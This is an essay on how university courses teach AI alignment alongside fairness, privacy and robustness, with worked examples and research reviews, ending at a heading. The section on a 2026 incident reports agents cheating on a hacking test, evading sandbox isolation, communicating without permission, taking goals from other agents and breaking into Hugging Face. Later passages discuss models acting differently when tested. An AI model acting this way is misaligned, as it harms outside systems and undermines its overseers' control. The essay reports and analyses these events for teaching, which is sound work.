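Alex Gittens's seminar at RPI makes alignment one of five areas, with the same status as fairness or privacy. The unit has a fixed size, so it can't take over the term. But a course can cover alignment without covering catastrophic risk. The seminar's examples of bad output, such as toxic or illegal text, are all things a chatbot can produce in one conversation with one person.

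Gittens also counts biased and privacy-sensitive output as failures of alignment, so a teacher could teach fairness and privacy as part of alignment. The teacher could include robustness too, since a jailbroken chatbot also breaks human norms. Some surveys of language models place all these topics under alignment.

To test the idea, students can ask whether a perfectly aligned system would pass the other units. Three cases from those units suggest it would not:

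- Someone subtracts one harmless count from another to learn whether X has the sickle cell trait. Differential privacy covers this leak, and a rule about acceptable answers probably would not.
- A court has to choose between equal precision and equal error rates. "Follow human norms" doesn't settle the choice, because each option satisfies one norm of fairness and breaks another.
- A lender wants to exclude a group and trains a model that does so. The model does what its designers intend, so by one common definition it is aligned.

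Alignment can include fairness, privacy, robustness and interpretability when the subject is what a chatbot writes. This grouping works badly for published statistics and for decisions about people, where privacy and fairness have their exact definitions. A course built on it would probably teach privacy and fairness as kinds of bad output and leave out the proofs.

### Asking how far a harm could spread

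A course could instead raise catastrophic risk in every unit, because the same kind of failure can be more or less severe. If one lender uses a biased model, it harms that lender's applicants, but if every lender uses the same model, the people it rejects have no other lender to try.

Whether many systems could fail together is a separate question from how often each one fails. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use diagnostic software that fails on one day in 100. If each hospital has different software and the failures are independent, about ten hospitals have a failure on a typical day, and the chance of more than 30 on the same day is below one in a million. If all of them use one model that fails everywhere at once, the average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 fail together on one day in 100. A test that reports only the failure rate gives 1 percent in both cases.

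Boaz Barak (2025), in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, has his Harvard students ask a related question, whether each safety concern would get better or worse with scale. By scale he means the data and computing power that go into a system, its capabilities and how widely people use it. The conflict between fairness definitions shrinks as predictions improve, but cheating on tests can get worse because a more capable system finds cleverer ways to cheat.

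Sorting by harm also separates the properties on the list. *We have no Science of safe AI*, from the European think tank CFG, summarises an expert consensus report that divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Bias and loss of control both count as malfunctions, while privacy is a systemic risk, alongside disruption to the labour market. Malfunctions range from a product used in the wrong setting to an autonomous system that nobody can control, so severity still has to be judged separately.

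The weakness of this plan is that it gives students no technique for answering the question. They can calculate a false positive rate, but they can only estimate how far a harm might spread, and a teacher short of time will be tempted to skip the question. It also suits some catastrophic risks better than others. Loss of control may not be a small failure that has spread, because a system that works around its operators' restrictions is a different problem from one that makes mistakes in many places.

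### Testing the list on the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. An agent is a model that can run programs and take many steps towards a goal. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test of hacking skill, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Agents stuck on such tasks found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, and they looked for ways to cheat. These 198 tasks made up 93 percent of those discussed on the agents' message board during the incident.

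Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which mostly covered a single week. The team had to rely on AI tools it calls "often-unreliable" to read more than a thousand long transcripts, so the details are less certain than the general picture.

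The table takes the five properties in turn.

| Property | Where it applies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Nowhere | The whole incident |
| Privacy | The agents took a limited amount of private data | They broke into servers to get it, so private training would not have helped |
| Robustness | Some agents acted on other agents' messages, much as a chatbot may follow a malicious prompt | No outside attacker started it |
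| Interpretability | The agents' written reasoning showed what they were doing | OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on these tests |
| Alignment | The agents cheated and went far beyond their tasks | Weak isolation and a slow response to warnings |

If catastrophic risk has to go under one topic, alignment fits best. OpenAI identifies four kinds of misaligned behaviour: cheating for a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The cheating resembles reward over-optimization, except that most agents already had the correct answer. They wrongly inferred that the scorer would also check how they had found it. METR concludes that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in gained them nothing.

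An alignment unit that studies one model at a time would still miss some of these risks, because agents can communicate without authorization or adopt each other's goals only when there are several of them. In one case, an agent noted in its reasoning that it was not authorized to harm real infrastructure, and it paused. It continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Studying models one at a time would also miss the danger of the two chatbots that each explain half of a poison recipe.

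The incident also bears on a more basic objection to property lists. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the way people deploy it. OpenAI's evidence fits the reply better. In a test it built afterwards, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, which supports working on the surrounding system. But unauthorized communication had also become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, so training mattered too. The hundredfold figure is OpenAI's own, since the investigators' report did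 not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, as one of them, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), notes in a summary.

None of the five properties covers the organisational failure. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to an outage in early July did not know how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Accountability, which is on the European, NIST and Wing lists, comes closer to covering this, though a lecture on who answers for a decision may never cover who receives an alarm. Security is also on those lists, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment and security had failed equally. A course limited to the five properties has no obvious place for sandboxes, the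 isolated environments that were supposed to contain the agents.

This case is also hard to classify by severity. The agents took limited private data and some credentials, and OpenAI says its customers' data were unaffected. Judged by outcome alone, this was a moderate break-in. Students also need to ask what limited the harm and what might have happened without it. For example, an OpenAI security alert started the investigation on 19 July, the same day that agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Barak's list of possible topics includes lessons from aviation safety and "leading indicators" of catastrophic risk, both of which are useful for judging near misses.

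### Courses devoted to AI safety

Another option is to teach catastrophic risk in a separate course. Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), taught by Barak, had 13 weekly sessions of almost three hours. They covered how developers train language models, attacks and security, written specifications for model behaviour, AI systems that improve themselves, scheming (when a model hides its aims), economic effects, interpretability, and military and surveillance uses. The course received 274 expressions of interest. Barak capped enrolment and asked applicants to replicate a research result, and Harvard's official evaluation lists an audience of 65.

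Barak (2025) had a full term to teach AI safety, but wrote partway through, in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, that a "breadth course" can't go deep into any topic and that many of its topics deserve courses of their own. He postponed the material on catastrophic risks to mid-October because a group exercise had overrun. If catastrophic risk can be postponed in a course on AI safety, it will be at least as likely to be postponed in a combined course with one alignment unit.

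Princeton's COS 598A (2025), a seminar led by Peter Henderson, covers specifying what a system should do, then ways of checking it, then governance. Students debate research papers in panels, and the audience scores each paper before and after the debate. Stanford's CS 120 (2025) concentrates on current methods and their limits, with weekly quizzes and a final project. The table compares the three courses by session titles, and the Princeton column covers weeks up to mid-April.

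| Subject | Harvard | Princeton | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No session | No week; one reading on child-welfare screening | Named in the overview; no lecture |
| Privacy | No session, though one covers surveillance | No week | No lecture |
| Robustness and attacks | One session | One week | Two lectures |
| Interpretability | One session | One week | One lecture |
| Several agents together | No session | One week | Part of one lecture |

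Students in these courses can therefore miss the definitions of group fairness, the proof that they conflict, and differential privacy. Some of these topics may come up in readings or projects, but none appears in a session title. Barak's early plan, in *Call for suggestions*, listed bias and surveillance among the ways AI could go wrong, but the course gave part of a session to surveillance and none to bias.

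Elad Hazan's earlier Princeton seminar, *AI Safety & Alignment*, which his *Teaching* page dates to fall 2023, excluded fairness because other courses covered it. That is reasonable if students take those courses too. Tan and colleagues similarly describe safety education as complementary to AI ethics but distinct from it. The university safety courses in their sample usually teach how models work, then safety concepts, then evaluation. The paper doesn't list fairness among the usual safety concepts.

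Combined courses also leave things out. They rarely cover self-improving systems, monitoring of agents or the behaviour of groups of agents, and the Hugging Face incident involved the last two. A department that can offer both courses should do so and tell students what each leaves out. If it can offer only one, the best compromise is probably to keep alignment as a unit, spend ten minutes on severity at the end of each of the other units, and devote one session to a real incident.

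Teachers of either kind of course can also use the work of Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. His paper with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, is the easier choice for a single session, while his textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, makes more sense for a whole course. The bibliography of *A+AI* (2024) lists both. Hendrycks has also recorded lectures on machine-learning safety that emphasise long-term, high-consequence risks.

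### Whether long-term risk is too speculative to teach

Some teachers would keep long-term risk out of a technical course because nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, which leaves students nothing to measure, and because forecasts vary enormously. In the introduction to his course, Barak plots predictions for the next decade that range from utopia to catastrophe. OpenAI's o3 model supplied the figures for economic growth and life expectancy, and Barak warns that they are illustrative and did not come from the forecasters. Students can't check numbers like these. Forecasts can also be too cautious. Barak cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who gave AI less than an 8 percent chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

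Stanford's course leans towards this view but still covers the subject. It concentrates on current problems and has a lecture called "Needs for AI Safety Today: Beyond the Hype". Its syllabus notes that white men in rich countries wrote much of the recent literature on existential risk, and asks students to consider how an author's position affects their views. Hazan's reading list had a section for critics of AI risk, including François Chollet's 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Teaching catastrophic risk could also take time from fairness, which already gets fewer than a tenth of the sessions in the schedules counted earlier.

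The events of 2026 weaken the claim that there is nothing to study. OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot" and says that present capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it "a major warning shot". Teachers now have two detailed reports, with counts, a timeline and extracts from the agents' reasoning. Harvard had already scheduled an experiment for October 2025 on how impossible tasks or conflicting objectives lead a model to lie or scheme, and impossible tasks later contributed to the July attack.

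The incident is much weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. The agents were pursuing a test score, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Concluding from this that a system could permanently escape human control requires assumptions about future capabilities and safeguards that go beyond the reports. The objection is still a good reason not to teach a probability of extinction as a finding, but it no longer justifies leaving out loss of control.

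A good assignment would give students both reports and a list of claims, and ask what supports each one:

- "About 700 agents joined the attack" is an outside estimate from incomplete records.
- "Monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach" is OpenAI's own estimate, and it had improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight.
- "More capable agents could escape control permanently" is an extrapolation, and students should say what evidence would make it more or less likely.

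## What alignment teaching took from fairness teaching

Computer scientists began turning fairness, a contested subject, into lectures and assignments in about 2017. Fairness teachers have since had to answer detailed criticism of what they left out. Alignment is also contested, and courses on it now follow many of the same steps, although there is little evidence that their teachers copied them from fairness courses.

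### The first fairness courses

In the autumn of 2017, three researchers each taught a course on fairness and ethics in machine learning. Moritz Hardt, who had co-written the paper on equalized odds, led a graduate seminar at the University of California, Berkeley, which filled up ten days before the first class (*CS 294*, Hardt, 2017). He spent about seven classes each on causality and on measurement and sampling, and fewer on statistical definitions of fairness. One class examined crime surveys, and another covered critiques of algorithmic decision-making. Half the grade was for participation and half for a project. On the first day, Hardt said the goal was to understand a complex social problem well enough to contribute to a technical discussion of it.

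Arvind Narayanan divided his Princeton course into nine modules and moved the one on definitions and their conflicts up to second place so that the class would reach the technical content quickly, according to his *Annotated reading list for COS 597E* (Narayanan, 2017). Students answered questions in writing before each discussion. One question asked how ProPublica, the news organization that accused COMPAS of bias, could calculate error rates. A lender, for example, never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. ProPublica could calculate them because it followed defendants whom courts had released, including many whom the tool had labelled high risk.

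The third course was Solon Barocas's *Ethics and Policy in Data Science* at Cornell (Barocas, 2017), which aimed to bring technical precision to moral debates about automated decisions. The notes from the three courses became the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023). Dozens of courses have used their material, according to Hardt's research institute. One of these, *Fairness and Algorithmic Decision Making*, credits the book and the three original courses.

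### From a worry to a homework

The COMPAS dispute shows how fairness became teachable. People worried that courts were treating black defendants unfairly. Researchers turned that worry into a definition, such as equal false positive rates, and then into a metric, the gap between black and white defendants' rates. ProPublica's published data became a benchmark for comparing methods. Programmers then built toolkits to compute the metric, and teachers could assign homework in which students measure the gap and reduce it.

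Hardt's and Narayanan's 2017 courses relied mostly on discussion and projects. Later courses went further. A 2018 Duke University course on fairness and privacy had homework and small projects, and spent one class on how the two conflict. In 2022, the University of Pennsylvania's *Ethical Algorithm Design* started with ProPublica's article and the COMPAS questionnaire, moved on to the company's reply and the dataset, and then covered the theorem on conflicting definitions of fairness, followed by algorithms for fair classification.

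Each step gives students something more exact to work on and teachers something easier to mark, but it can also leave out part of the original concern. Much of the criticism of technical fairness is about these omissions.

### What the critics said was missing

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) describe five "traps" in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They argue that computer scientists learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs, which hides the people and institutions around it.

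- **Framing.** The model's fairness is not the court's. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 20 percent of law-abiding defendants in each of two groups. If judges detain 90 percent of the flagged people in one group and 60 percent in the other, and release everyone else, they jail 18 percent of law-abiding defendants in the first group and 12 percent in the second.
- **Portability.** Programmers value code that works anywhere, but a fairness method built for hiring may make no sense in a court, or even in a court in another district.
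- **Formalism.** A formula cannot capture everything people mean by fairness. An employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, but firing the same person for another reason can be legal, although the outcome is identical.
- **Ripple effects.** A new tool changes how people behave. When two similar hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians fought over who could interpret the results.
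- **Solutionism.** A designer who starts with a model never asks whether anyone should build it.

Selbst and colleagues suggest drawing the system's boundary to include at least one technical part and one social part, such as the risk score and the judge who reads it.

Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, criticize treating a metric as if it were fairness. Equal error rates can hide that a tool makes too many errors for everyone. They also object to calling the theorem in the fairness unit the "impossibility of fairness", because it rules out only a perfect balance of three statistics. They think the phrase invites researchers to treat every choice as equally legitimate, when the theorem shows only that there are "no easy answers". They add that researchers rely too much on a few datasets, chiefly COMPAS and the Adult income data.

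A third criticism concerns who does the teaching. *You Can't Sit With Us* (Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei, 2021) surveyed 254 AI ethics courses at 132 universities. Computer science departments ran 83, and explicitly interdisciplinary departments ran four. Only one course explained how methods differ between disciplines, and none explicitly discussed the limits of its own discipline's approach. Several computer science courses consisted mainly of technical projects or problem sets. Raji and colleagues call the ideal graduate of such courses an "ethical unicorn", a programmer who supposedly needs no help from lawyers, sociologists or the people affected.

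These counts are somewhat uncertain because Raji and colleagues could read full syllabi for only 84 courses, and a teacher may discuss a method's limits without listing them in the syllabus. The isolation was also mutual. About 52 percent of the courses were in the humanities, social sciences or professional schools, and they rarely assigned books by computer scientists.

### Replies and changes

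Much of the criticism fits the research papers better than it fits the first courses. Hardt's second class was on a law article that Selbst had co-written with Barocas, and a course with seven classes on measurement hardly treats data as neutral. In *About the book*, a page on the textbook's website, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that a narrow technical framing may tempt businesses to avoid questions of power. As an example, they note that equal accuracy across races does not settle whether anyone should use face recognition in public spaces or what oversight it needs.

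Some of the critics were also criticizing their own work. Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, two of Selbst's co-authors, had helped write a paper on removing bias from training data, and both Hardt and Narayanan put it on their reading lists. Selbst and colleagues use that paper to illustrate the portability and formalism traps. They call most of the field's individual contributions excellent and do not ask researchers to give up mathematics.

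Narayanan had already replied to the general complaint in his course, where he told students to be "cautiously optimistic" about automated decisions because people can detect, measure and reduce bias more easily in a program than in a person. He listed Bernard Harcourt's book *Against Prediction* as the opposing view. Formal definitions also explained the COMPAS dispute by showing that the two sides were measuring different things. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, accepts that the incompatibility between definitions limits any practical effort at algorithmic justice, and proposes moving from formal to "substantive" fairness.

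It is harder to show that teachers changed their courses because of the critics. *Fairness and Algorithmic Decision Making* includes the limits of quantification among its learning goals. Some instructors now ask students to work out how a system affects different groups and to design with those groups in mind. Zhang, Suresh and Netter interviewed 14 instructors to study this approach in *Designing Stakeholder-Based Pedagogy for AI Ethics Education*. Andrews and colleagues wrote a rubric of 20 criteria for judging a syllabus, including whether it puts fairness metrics in context and names the harms involved.

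The old division between technical and social teaching seems to persist, however. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris, 2026) cites both abstraction critiques and compares six courses in detail. The most technical courses paid less attention to how organisations use a system, and those with the strongest social criticism often did not explain the technical causes of the harm. Courses that built assignments around cases or projects combined the technical and social sides best. This is an early result, and three of the six courses belong to one degree programme.

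### The same steps in alignment

The table sets alignment teaching beside fairness teaching, with an example of what each step can lose.

| Step | Fairness | Alignment | What can drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Equal false positive rates | Answers that people prefer | Reasons behind the difference or the preference |
| Metric | Gap between two groups' rates | Reward model's score, or share of harmful requests refused | Errors that affect everyone; answers that only look good |
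| Benchmark | COMPAS and Adult datasets | Preference comparisons; fixed sets of test prompts | Other places, people and uses |
| Toolkit | Software that computes the gap | Software that runs preference training | Whether to build the system |
| Student work | Measure a gap and reduce it | Train on preferences, or replicate a result | What happens once people use the system |

Preference data raises a problem that students will recognise from the fairness unit. Suppose 80 percent of the people comparing answers prefer a blunt style and 20 percent find it insulting. If the original model writes both styles equally often, the formula for RLHF (training on people's comparisons) gives a model that is blunt 80 percent of the time when λ, the weight on the penalty for changing the model, is 1. When λ is 0.1, the odds of a blunt answer rise to 4^10, or about a million to one. The model then almost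 never writes in the style the minority prefers, even though the training followed the formula exactly. Students can ask who made the comparisons, just as they asked who recorded the arrests in the court data.

Safety benchmarks can mislead in a similar way to fairness metrics. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a list of dangerous questions, but it is useless to a nurse who asks for the maximum safe dose of a drug. Adding harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones lowers that model's score. The portability problem remains, because an answer that is right for the nurse may be wrong for an anonymous teenager.

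Replication projects are the closest match between fairness and alignment teaching, and Harvard asks applicants to its AI safety course to reproduce a research result. Public data made replication easy in fairness, where Alexandra Chouldechova could recheck ProPublica's figures on thousands of defendants. In alignment, a student may need the original model and a lot of computing power. Even a successful replication confirms only the reported number, so a student who reproduces a rise in the learned reward still has to check whether people would like the model's answers.

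### Influence or resemblance

There is good evidence of influence between some of these fields. Cynthia Dwork co-wrote both the founding paper on differential privacy and the paper on individual fairness, and the second paper proves a link between the two ideas. A syllabus that credits the Berkeley, Cornell and Princeton courses is equally clear evidence of influence within fairness teaching.

The evidence for influence on alignment teaching is weaker. Some teachers cover both subjects. Mark Bun's course at Boston University assigns the fairness textbook, but its alignment classes rely on research papers. Narayanan has moved from teaching fairness to writing about safety. He and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of a model, which closely resembles the warning about the framing trap, but he makes this argument as a critic of much safety work, not as a teacher of alignment.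 Alex Gittens's syllabus at RPI lists avoiding bias among the aims of alignment, which shows an overlap in subject matter but not in method.

Brian Christian's popular book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) connects fairness and alignment most directly. It starts with biased data, fairness and transparency, then moves to reinforcement learning and how machines might learn human values. A teacher could build a course on that sequence, but the book is not evidence that teachers have done so.

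Other evidence suggests that the two subjects were kept separate. Barocas and colleagues deliberately left AI safety out of their fairness textbook, along with adversarial attacks and job losses, and Elad Hazan left fairness out of his safety seminar at Princeton. But both subjects did appear in general ethics classes, where Raji and colleagues found that computer science syllabi often referred to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of very capable AI. So either subject could have influenced how the other was taught.

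Fairness and alignment courses probably resemble each other mainly because both come from machine learning, where researchers compare methods on shared datasets with agreed metrics and their students expect similar assignments. Teachers of the two subjects could have arrived at similar courses independently.

### Where the precedent misleads

Fairness teachers could use a legal idea of harm. In US employment law, a selection rate for one group below 80 percent of another's is a common warning sign of discrimination. If an employer hires 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's rate is 60 percent of the men's. Selbst and colleagues stress that this is only a first step, because a court then asks whether the hiring test relates to the job and whether a less discriminatory one would work as well. The law still gave students a standard from outside computer science. Alignment has no comparable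 legal test for whether a system has the right aims.

Work on fairness also began with decisions that people could count, such as loans and jail terms. An auditor can compare those decisions with later outcomes, even if some outcomes are missing, but a chatbot's answer to an open question often has no outcome to check.

The most important difference is that a language model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas COMPAS gives a defendant the same score whether or not a researcher is watching. Suppose a model misbehaves on 5 percent of ordinary requests, recognises 90 percent of test prompts as tests, and behaves well on those. Testers who try 10,000 prompts will see about 50 failures, or 0.5 percent. This estimate is precise but ten times too low, and more prompts of the same kind won't correct it. They need tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, or evidence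 from the model's internals or from monitoring it after deployment.

This contrast isn't absolute. Selbst and colleagues point out that people change their behaviour when someone measures them, so a judge may follow a risk score more carefully during a study. Alignment teachers have to worry about the system itself reacting to a test, as well as the people around it, who have long concerned fairness teachers.

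### Reasons to reject the analogy

Some of the fairness critics' arguments count against treating fairness as an early version of alignment. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of institutions such as courts and employers, so calling a model fair on its own is a category error. Describing discrimination as misalignment repeats that error, because it suggests a better model would solve the problem. It can also shift attention from the company that chose to use the system to the engineers who trained it.

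Fairness methods miss the failures that worry safety researchers most. For example, no fairness metric would have detected the attack on Hugging Face. Group fairness concerns average rates over many decisions, while a safety researcher may need to rule out a single disastrous action. Even if everyone agreed on what a system should do, training might still give it a different aim.

Both objections are strong reasons to teach fairness and alignment in separate units with separate definitions. They are weaker reasons to avoid using fairness as a warning about method, because a reward score can replace the original concern as easily as an error rate can. A teacher who covers fairness first can later give students a refusal benchmark and ask them to find the five traps in it.

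## Teaching how the properties affect one another

The best reason to teach fairness, privacy, robustness, interpretability and alignment in one course is that they affect one another. Improving one may damage another, and a student who learns about them only in separate units may never think to check. Experiments since 2019 support this argument, and also show that the size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on the dataset and on what the researchers measure.

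### Private training and small groups

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) cut the number of eights in MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of every other digit. They then trained the same network with and without DP-SGD. The network trained without it classified 97 percent of eights and 99 percent of twos correctly. The network trained with it (ε = 6.23) classified 98 percent of twos correctly but only 77 percent of eights.

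They then tried the two parts of DP-SGD separately. Clipping alone and noise alone each left the accuracy on eights at 93 percent, so most of the drop in accuracy came from the combination. A batch of 256 images contained two or three eights and about 28 of each other digit, so the eights contributed far less to the total gradient, while the noise was the same. The network also learns a rare digit slowly, which keeps that digit's gradients large, and clipping shrinks large gradients the most.

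When a training set had 500 images of darker-skinned faces and 29,500 of lighter-skinned ones, private training also reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. But models trained with and without privacy both did well on reptiles, a fairly rare class in a set of nature photographs, so group size does not fully explain accuracy.

Later work complicated this finding. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that on two datasets about people, Adult and Dutch, the minority group did not always lose more accuracy. A 2023 study by de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that much of the harm came from reusing training settings, such as the learning rate, from models trained without differential privacy.

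Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested that suggestion on six datasets at ε = 5. Private training significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of them. The result also depended on the measure. On Adult, for example, the accuracy gap widened, but the gap in how well the scores ranked people did not. Choosing new settings for the private model raised overall accuracy on all six datasets but narrowed the accuracy gap on only three. Each trial run also uses the private data again, so tuning adds to the privacy loss.

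In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) derive a theoretical bound on a group's error in a small network. The bound rises when the group is rarer, when clipping shrinks its gradients more, or when the features that identify its members are weaker. They also question the popular remedy of training on public data first and using private data only for fine-tuning. In their test, one network reached 91 percent accuracy when the private images resembled the public ones, and 37 percent when the private images were rotated by 67.5 degrees. They don't report results for ordinary fine-tuning on the same images, so privacy may not explain the whole drop.

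PATE is another private training method, in which many models train on separate parts of the data and vote, with added noise, on the labels for a final model. *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, cites evidence that PATE may widen gaps less than DP-SGD at similar privacy levels.

### A calculation with two groups

Students can see both causes of the gap without training a model. Suppose a city publishes the average income of two groups. In the large group, 500 people earn $30,000 and 500 earn $50,000. In the small group, 40 people earn $20,000 and 10 earn $120,000. Both averages are $40,000.

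The city clips each income to a limit, adds up the clipped incomes in each group, adds Laplace noise with scale limit/ε, and divides by the size of the group. The sizes are public and each person belongs to one group, so the same ε covers both results. With a limit of $50,000 and ε = 1:

1. The noise on each total has a standard deviation of √2 × $50,000, or about $70,700.
2. Divided by 1,000 people, that is $71, or 0.18 percent of the true average.
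3. Divided by 50 people, it is $1,414, or 3.5 percent.
4. Clipping cuts ten incomes in the small group from $120,000 to $50,000. The group's average falls to $26,000, which is 35 percent too low.

Clipping does not affect the large group because nobody in it earns more than $50,000.

| Clipping limit | ε | Noise error, 1,000 people | Noise error, 50 people | Clipping error, 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
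| $50,000 | 1 | 0.18% | 3.5% | 35% |
| $120,000 | 1 | 0.42% | 8.5% | 0 |
| $50,000 | 0.1 | 1.8% | 35% | 35% |
| $120,000 | 0.1 | 4.2% | 85% | 0 |

The noise error is always 20 times larger for the small group, because the group is 20 times smaller. The choice of limit also affects fairness. At ε = 1, the lower limit is better for the large group but much worse for the small one, so a city that looks only at the large group's figure will choose the lower limit and hurt the minority. Giving both groups the same noise error would require ε = 20 for the small group, which allows a ratio of about 485 million and so provides almost no privacy protection.

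A follow-up question shows how combining two correct methods can produce a false privacy guarantee. In the fairness unit, a company gave the records of well-rated women a weight of 1.75. If students multiply clipped gradients by that weight, one record can change the sum by 1.75 times the clipping limit, but the noise is still scaled for a change no larger than the limit, so the reported ε is too low. If they apply the weight before clipping, the guarantee holds, but clipping cancels the weight on every gradient that was already over the limit. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warn that developers cannot directly combine this kind of reweighting with DP-SGD.

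### Adversarial training and the harder classes

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a network with and without adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Every category has the same number of images, so a shortage of images in some categories cannot explain the gaps they found between categories.

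| Class | Error on unaltered images, ordinary training | Error on unaltered images, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The ordinary network got every attacked image wrong, so adversarial training improved accuracy under attack for all four classes. Cars gained the most, and cats lost the most accuracy on unaltered images.

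A one-dimensional example can show students how robustness affects fairness. Suppose one class has values centred on −2 with standard deviation 1, and another has values centred on +2 with standard deviation 2. The second class is harder to classify because its values are more spread out. The best single cut-off is −0.34, which gives errors of 4.8 percent on the easy class and 12.1 percent on the hard one. If an attacker can move any value by 1, the best cut-off becomes 0.24, which is closer to the hard class. On unaltered values, the errors are then 1.3 and 18.9 percent. The average error rises only from 8.5 to 10.1 percent, but the gap between the classes grows from about 7 points to almost 18, so students who report only the average will miss most of the change.

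*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found that robustness differed between classes across many datasets and network designs, and reports that giving weak classes more weight in training lowered overall accuracy or robustness. *GF-Score* (2026) cites gaps in robust accuracy of more than 30 points between classes and lists several proposed repairs. These all change the training, so they don't help a company that bought its model. *GF-Score* offers a way to measure the gap in a finished model.

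Xu and colleagues point out that a face-recognition system trained this way might protect some ethnic communities less than others. The experiment above, however, compares kinds of object, such as cats, rather than demographic groups, so a teacher should present it as evidence about a mechanism that could also affect people.

### Robust models and explanations that reveal training data

Membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a record was in the training data, links robustness to privacy. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested six defences in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*. Three train on attacked images, and three train the network so that its robustness is easier to certify. All six made membership inference easier. The attacker's advantage, measured as twice the margin over random guessing, was up to 4.5 times as large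 as with undefended models on a set of faces, 3.5 times on CIFAR-10 and twice on pictures of clothing.

Students can work out part of this effect from four accuracy figures. One robust CIFAR-10 model classified 99 percent of its training images and 87 percent of new images correctly, compared with 100 and 95 percent for the ordinary model. Suppose an attacker guesses that an image came from the training set whenever the model classifies it correctly, and half the images did come from the training set. Against the robust model, the attacker guesses correctly for 99 percent of the training images and 13 percent of the others, or 56 percent overall. Against the ordinary model, the overall figure is 52.5 percent. The attacker's advantage, which equals the gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones, is 12 points against the robust model and 5 against the ordinary one. Better attacks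 widen the difference.

Robust training makes a model's answers steady around each training image, but this steadiness carries over only partly to new images, which makes the training images easier to identify. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) gives this explanation and asks whether robustness must always reduce privacy. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2023), which Binkyte and colleagues cite, gives statisticians reason to doubt that it must. That paper concerns a different kind of robustness, in which a few corrupted records cannot change an estimate much, so the estimate reveals little about any one record. Students should therefore identify which kind of robustness is involved before they predict its effect on privacy.

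Explanations can also reveal whether a record was in a model's training data. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, reviews attacks that exploit LIME, whose simple local formula can differ depending on whether the explained record was included. He gives no success rates, so it is hard to judge from this evidence how serious the leak is in practice.

A model's explanations can leak information about its training data. Suppose an explanation lists how fast the model's predicted probability p changes with each feature. In logistic regression, that rate is the feature's weight times p(1 − p). Models are often more confident about records they were trained on. If p is 0.99 for a training record and 0.8 for a new one, the rates are 0.0099 and 0.16 times the weight. An attacker who sees only the explanation can guess that a record with rates near zero was in the training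 data.

Private training limits this attack, because an explanation computed from the finished model is post-processing. The protection fails if the explanation tool uses the training records, for example to pick "typical" values. Private training can also make explanations less faithful to the model. Cresswell cites a study that found this deterioration was severe across many network designs and kinds of data.

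### Preference training

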